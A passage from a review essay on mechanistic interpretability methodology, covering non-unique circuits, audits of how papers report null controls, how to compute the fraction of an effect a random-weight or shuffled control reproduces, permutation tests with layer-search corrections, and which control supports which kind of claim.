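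They also tested the reverse, removing each circuit from the model. For all four circuits, this did more damage than removing random circuits of equal size from the rest of the model. *Circuit Condensation*, which trains models to concentrate a task in fewer connections, found a similar difference. Removing its indirect-object circuits lowered median accuracy to 0.52, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98.

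In the removal test for the indirect-object and later-year tasks, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt with key words changed, but not when they replaced them with zeros. A likely reason is that a model whose activations all come from another prompt processes that prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes conflicting activations from two prompts.

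### Several circuits for one network

More than one circuit can pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, where an interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with its activations.

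They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. Interventions on the network's neurons matched an algorithm perfectly under 159 different assignments, including some for each algorithm. The usual criteria were therefore not enough to determine which algorithm the network used or where.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter, but the different logic gates are substantively different explanations of how the network works.

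The implications for language models are less clear. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also tiny. They acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to large models, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

There is now evidence of non-uniqueness in language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits for a single task that share few connections but are about equally faithful. Yavuz found something similar with questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Setting 12 neurons to the values they had on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the answer from Scar to Simba, which is the answer to an intermediate step. Across three small models, setting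 12 neurons this way made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, either of two separate subsets of the neurons was enough to do this.

Different circuits needn't mean different algorithms, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They used words of different frequencies and ran each extraction three times. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three extractions for the same frequency range. Yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data. Connections that seemed specific to one frequency range helped with the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as with their own, while the same number of random connections helped very little.

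The circuits had a small advantage on their own frequency range, roughly 2 to 3 percentage points under resampling. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the resampling, because it wasn't statistically significant under mean ablation and nearly vanished under zero ablation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the three largest models the estimated advantage was bigger under mean ablation, at 5 to 7 points, but too noisy to be significant. Under zero ablation, those models performed so poorly that there was hardly any advantage left to measure.

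## How often readings prove generic, and which control supports which claim

Nobody knows what share of interpretability readings would fail a suitable null control. Nobody has even counted how many papers report one, although several recent audits address related questions.

### What the audits counted

In the largest survey, *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainable-AI papers from three major machine-learning conferences. In 56% of the papers, the researchers said they had tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model. But none of the 20 questions covers random weights, shuffled labels or any other null control, so the 56% mixes strong tests with weak ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 people who use these methods. Among them, 38% relied on some kind of sanity check,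 and 24% either hadn't checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, audited something closer to controls, which is whether researchers state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Suppose overwriting a head's output changes the model's answer. This shows that the model normally computes its answer through that head only if the change doesn't also activate a dormant route elsewhere in the network. Lin and Liu call such conditions identification assumptions. They chose ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods, and a single coder judged each on four points:

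- Causal claims: two abstracts make an explicit causal claim and eight imply one, but none names the basis for it.
- Assumptions: no paper has a section on identification assumptions, though six discuss them in part.
- Falsifiability: no paper tests whether its causal claim could be false, and three analyse how sensitive their results are.
- Substitution: five papers offer a score, such as faithfulness, in place of an argument that the score supports the claim. Three do so in part, and the two that don't are themselves critiques of such scores.

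Lin and Liu selected these papers deliberately and say the counts don't estimate prevalence. Even a random sample of ten would have been too small to estimate it, because if 26% of all papers had a section on assumptions, ten random papers would contain none about 5% of the time.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and neither found a section dedicated to listing assumptions. This adds little evidence, because the coders saw only abstracts and details such as the title and venue, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. The coders also often disagreed, so the number of papers that substitute a score for an argument is 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolve the disagreements. Even without listing its assumptions, a paper can report excellent null controls.

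A narrower audit, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026), covers five papers whose experiments switch off one SAE latent and measure how much the model's predictions change. A latent is active at many tokens, so the researcher has to choose where to measure. Four of the papers don't state the position, and the fifth describes a single hand-picked token. Noël notes that the researchers may well have used controls that they didn't describe.

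The omission matters because researchers usually pick the token where the latent is most active, and that token differs between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, varying one training choice at a time. Differences between the SAEs in how much particular latents matter accounted for 7.6% of the variance when each SAE was measured at its own tokens. This fell to roughly zero when Noël measured all six at the same tokens.

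In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to evaluate 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI research agents and 10 by people, by running the code as well as reading the papers. Over 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the results support the conclusions. These rates make the projects look worse than they were, because a project counted as failing if it missed a single item in any of three runs, and many failures came from software problems such as missing packages. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had found, plus 51 that they had missed.

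None of this measures how often readings are generic, because a project with a missing file may still have found prompt-specific content, and code that runs perfectly can reproduce a generic reading every time.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism of published work. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them, and the guidelines aren't meant to be a definitive checklist. One draft guideline is to run a method on null baselines, such as random models or scrambled labels, and verify that the results get worse. If researchers also posted the controls that their findings passed, the platform could eventually provide the missing count of how often readings prove generic.

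### Why published failures don't give a rate

Suppose 200 of 1,000 readings are generic, and critics test and write up 40% of the generic ones but only 5% of the others, because failures make more interesting papers. The literature then contains 80 failures and 40 passes, a failure rate of 67%, when the true rate is 20%. The bias can also go the other way, since researchers may not publish a reading that fails their own controls.

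It is also unclear whether to count methods, papers or individual readings, and the three rates could differ greatly. For example, random copies of BERT matched the trained model on sentiment but not on parts of speech in the middle layers, so the same method failed the control on the first task and passed it on the second. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, raises a similar problem about models. Nobody has defined the population of language models that a study should represent, so nobody can say what a representative sample would be.

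Audits of other subjects show what a better census might look like. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines whether developers tested the claims in their technical reports on language models. It uses a random sample of 40 of the 64 eligible reports, stratified by year. Two language models independently coded every report and had to supply a quotation and page number for each value. Even so, one report contributed 9 of the 27 claims for 2025. None of the 9 had a controlled test, which pulled down that year's figure for controlled testing. A few interpretability papers with hundreds of readings each could distort a census in the same way.

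The coders would also have to judge each claim separately. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) looks at 25 published comparisons from research on tabular data. The controls supported three of four claims that a model responds to the meaning of the data, but only one of 18 claims that this meaning improves its predictions. For 11 of the 18 the control was inadequate, and for six the description was too vague to tell.

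### Real scores beside control scores

Most of the figures below come from experiments described in earlier sections. The steering result is from *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), which steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and used effect-matched random directions.

| Method and measure | Null control | Real score | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE: interpretability of latents | SAE with partly random weights | 0.90 | 0.87 |
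| SAE: identifying a concept from one latent | SAE with partly random weights | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe on ELMo: parts of speech | Untrained layers | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Sign patterns in Qwen 3.5-4B: concepts found | Random weights | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 |
| J-lens vectors: predicted side effects | Shuffled words | 0.70 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Verbaliser (LIT): factual questions | Original text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.64 |
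| Steering: effect on sycophancy | 320 random directions | 4.23 | 2.35 (95th percentile) |
| Swapping labelled features: state capitals | Random features | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Concept injection: rise in "yes" | Noise of equal length | 21.1 points | 0.24 points |

Averaging these rows or ranking the methods by them would be a mistake, because each control removes something different and guessing would score 0.5 in some rows and close to zero in others.

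### What fraction of an effect the control reproduces

Subtracting the chance score makes the comparison more informative. If $R$ is the real score, $C$ the control's score and $F$ the floor, meaning the score that chance alone would give, the control reproduces this fraction of the effect:

$$f = \frac{C-F}{R-F}$$

For the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, the floor is 0.5 on both the interpretability and the probing test, so

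$$f_{\text{interpretability}} = \frac{0.87-0.50}{0.90-0.50} \approx 0.93, \qquad f_{\text{probing}} = \frac{0.69-0.50}{0.72-0.50} \approx 0.86$$

Dividing the raw scores would have given 0.97 and 0.96, which makes the controls look better than they are.

In the injection experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the floor is zero, since the probability of "yes" doesn't change if nobody injects anything:

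$$f_{\text{noise}} = \frac{0.24-0}{21.1-0} \approx 0.01$$

Noise therefore reproduces about 1% of the effect on average, while the partly random SAEs reproduce most of theirs. On the one prompt where noise had a sizeable effect, the fraction was 24% (10.9/45.1).

The choice of floor, meaning the score that counts as no effect, can change the conclusion. On the editing test, the control, an SAE with fixed random decoder directions, scored 0.554, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.720. With a floor of 0, the control reproduces 77% of the effect. With a floor of 0.5, which is probably about what an edit that does nothing would score, it reproduces only 25%. Researchers can find the right floor by scoring an edit that does nothing.

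The fraction is also unstable when the real score is close to chance. With a floor of 0.50, a real score of 0.52 and a control score of 0.51, $f$ is 50%, but changing the control score by 0.01 would move it to 0% or 100%.

A high fraction applies to only one measure and one control, so the same share of readings isn't necessarily generic. Noël also compared a trained SAE with Soft-Frozen Decoders using a different measure, the effect of switching off a latent. The trained SAE's latents had 1.11 times the effect of the Soft-Frozen Decoders' latents when the similarity limit was 0.8, and 1.36 times when it was 0.9. With a floor of zero, they therefore reproduce about 90% and 74% of the trained SAE's effect. An untrained dictionary reproduced about half.

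### Random draws and searches over layers

The fraction measures the size of a difference, and a permutation test asks whether chance could explain it. If four of 999 shuffles or random directions match or beat the real result, then

$$p = \frac{1+4}{999+1} = 0.005$$

If none of the 999 draws is at least as extreme as the observed result, $p$ is 0.001, the smallest value possible with that many draws. Many experiments use far fewer. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) mostly uses 20 shuffles for its label control, so $p$ can't fall below 1/21 (0.048). One of its random-vector controls uses a single draw, so $p$ can't fall below 0.5.

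Searching many layers for the best result makes a false positive much more likely. With 32 independent layers and a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one layer passes by luck is $1-0.95^{32}$, or 81%. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of layers, so the smallest p-value possible with 999 draws rises from 0.001 to 0.032. This correction is too strict if neighbouring layers give similar results, as they usually do.

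A better method is to repeat the search in every shuffle. For each shuffle $b$, the researcher records the highest score $T_{b,\ell}$ at any layer $\ell$ and compares it with the highest real score:

$$p_{\text{search}} = \frac{1+\#\{b:\max_\ell T_{b,\ell}\ge \max_\ell T_{\text{obs},\ell}\}}{B+1}$$

Suppose four of 999 shuffles beat the real score at layer 20, but 59 reach it at some layer. Counting the 59 instead of the four raises the p-value from 0.005 to 0.06. *Readable, Faithful, Used* applies this correction to a search over 1,089 locations in a model. It also chooses the best location on some of the data and scores it on the rest, because the highest score in a search is usually too high even when the effect is real.

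*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this inflation for probes on models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output only because the researchers had picked it on the test data. In another comparison, the middle layer's advantage was real, but an untrained copy of the model had the same pattern across layers, so the advantage came from the architecture.

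Researchers who choose a single statistic in advance, as in *Excess Separability* (2026), don't need to correct for testing multiple layers. They still need a correction if they compare the result with several kinds of control. Luo and colleagues used three kinds, so they multiplied their p-values by three. They began with 100 random directions of each kind, which made the smallest possible corrected p-value 3/101, or about 0.03. No result could have met their threshold of 0.01. They increased the number of directions to 320, which lowered the minimum to about 0.009.

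### Matching the control to the claim

When a lens lists *spider* for the question about the animal that spins webs, a researcher could make at least five claims about the reading, and each needs its own control.

To claim that *spider* is specific to this prompt, the researcher has to try other prompts. The word should disappear from the reading when the question describes an ant in the same format, and it shouldn't rank highly when the researcher applies the lens to the mean activation over many texts. With a large set of readings, the researcher can also shuffle them among the prompts and ask a judge how well each reading fits the prompt it is paired with. If the shuffled readings fit as well as the originals, the readings are generic.

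Showing that a model learned a representation requires a comparison with a model that has random weights. Swapping the prompt is not enough, because a random network also responds differently to different words. Randomising the interpretability tool instead of the model tests whether the tool's learned features are needed. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained SAE to detect that fine-tuning had changed a model, then repeated the analysis with a dictionary of random directions and still detected the change. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the activations, but it provides no evidence that the SAE's learned features were necessary to detect the change. The control used only one random dictionary.

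A claim about a particular direction needs a set of matched random directions as its control. It also needs an unsteered run, because random directions can affect the result too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a random direction lowered the share of story events in a target category by 6.6 percentage points. Steering along the probe's direction produced a share 23.7 points higher than random steering did, but only about 17 points higher than no steering. The experiment used only one random direction.

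A control can also be too similar to the real direction. For one control, Luo and colleagues built 320 vectors from the same pairs of opposite answers as the steering vector, but randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. Four of these vectors had a larger effect than the steering vector, so it failed the comparison at their threshold. However, all four had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the steering vector, and a quarter of all the control vectors had a similarity above 0.5.

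In the extreme case where every pair has the same difference $d$, any average with random signs is a multiple of $d$, so after rescaling, the control is either the steering vector or its exact opposite. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the similarities along with the p-value, but they don't conclude that the test is invalid.

To claim that the model uses *spider*, the researcher has to intervene, for example with the spider-to-ant swap, and show that an equal-sized change in an unrelated direction doesn't have the same effect. The assumptions that Lin and Liu ask for matter here because the intervention might also activate a route that the model doesn't normally use.

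To support the claim that a reading reveals more than the text does, a study has to compare the reading with what a capable reader can infer from the text alone. *Spider* would fail this comparison, because anyone can work it out from the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid the problem by using a transcript that is identical with and without an injection, so the text contains no clue about which concept they injected.

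Many published findings make several of these claims at once. For example, supporting the claim "The model used a learned representation of a spider to answer this question" requires comparisons with other prompts and with a model that has random weights, as well as an intervention. Each test is needed even if the claim passes the others.

### Reproducing an effect doesn't explain it

When a control with one property of the trained model reproduces the model's result, that does not establish that the property is the cause. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) show why in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, an October 2026 study of image classifiers. They measured how much of a layer's input a linear decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output, scored as the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers on new images. In 10 of 13 networks, layers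 with trained weights scored lower on average than the same layers with random weights.

The researchers investigated the gap by giving the random layers one property of the trained layers at a time. In AlexNet, the trained layers scored 0.103 lower than the random ones, and matching how often each unit fires lowered the random layers' score by 0.089. The researchers had decided in advance that a property explains the gap if matching it removes at least half of the squared difference summed over layers, and matching how often each unit fires met that threshold.

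The result is what one would expect if training lowers the score by making units fire less often. But it only shows that such firing rates are enough to lower the score in a random layer. The trained layer may lose the information in another way. Copying the directions that the trained weights act on lowered AlexNet's score by 0.021, and separately copying how strongly the weights stretch them lowered it by 0.020. Added to the effect of firing rates, these drops total 0.130, which is more than the whole gap, so the effects must overlap or interact. Spiridonov and colleagues say that their controls show associations, not causes.

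Trained and random weights can score the same even when training has changed the model, because the effects of several changes can nearly cancel out. In ResNet50 the gap was only 0.003, but copying the trained directions raised the score by 0.035, while copying the stretching and the firing rates lowered it by 0.021 and 0.022. The same could be true of a language model whose probes do no better than probes on a random copy.

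When the researchers shuffled the targets so that there was nothing to recover, larger nonlinear decoders still scored 0.11 to 0.12 on average. The main results use the linear decoder. In 18 of 20 cases, the gap between trained and random layers had the same sign with the largest decoder as with the linear one.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute for one method

The three views make different predictions, but most experiments vary only the prompt or only the model. To compare the views for a method such as the J-lens, researchers could vary both. They would fine-tune several copies of one model to have different secrets, give all of them the same random sample of prompts, and include copies with random weights. If $s_{pm}$ is how highly a chosen concept scores on prompt $p$ in model $m$, they could split it into

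$$s_{pm} = \mu + a_m + b_p + g_{pm} + e_{pm}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $a_m$ is whatever stays the same across prompts in one model. The term $b_p$ is what all the models share on one prompt, $g_{pm}$ is what a particular model does with a particular prompt, and $e_{pm}$ is the variation between rewordings of the prompt.

The random copies will reproduce most of the variation between prompts if the sceptics are right about the method. If its defenders are right, that variation will largely disappear with random weights, and swapping the listed concept for another will change the model's answer to match. If the third view is right, $a_m$ will be large and will reveal each copy's secret even on unrelated prompts. A large $b_p$ alone would be weak evidence, since a reader of the text might produce it too. Each view could be right about part of the score, and the experiment would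 then show how large each part is.

The researchers would have to fix the concepts, layers and token positions in advance. Noël's results show that a difference in position can easily be mistaken for a difference between the things being compared. They should also score every reading from the sample, including the uninteresting ones, to finally get a failure rate with a known denominator. If 20% of readings were generic, 200 independent readings would estimate the rate to within about 6 percentage points.

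Any estimate of how often readings prove generic would apply to one method and one family of models. Trott compared Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random seeds each, and looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at a similar stage of training in every size, but their positions in the network varied considerably. So even when a finding carries over to another model, researchers may have to search for the right layer again and correct for that search.
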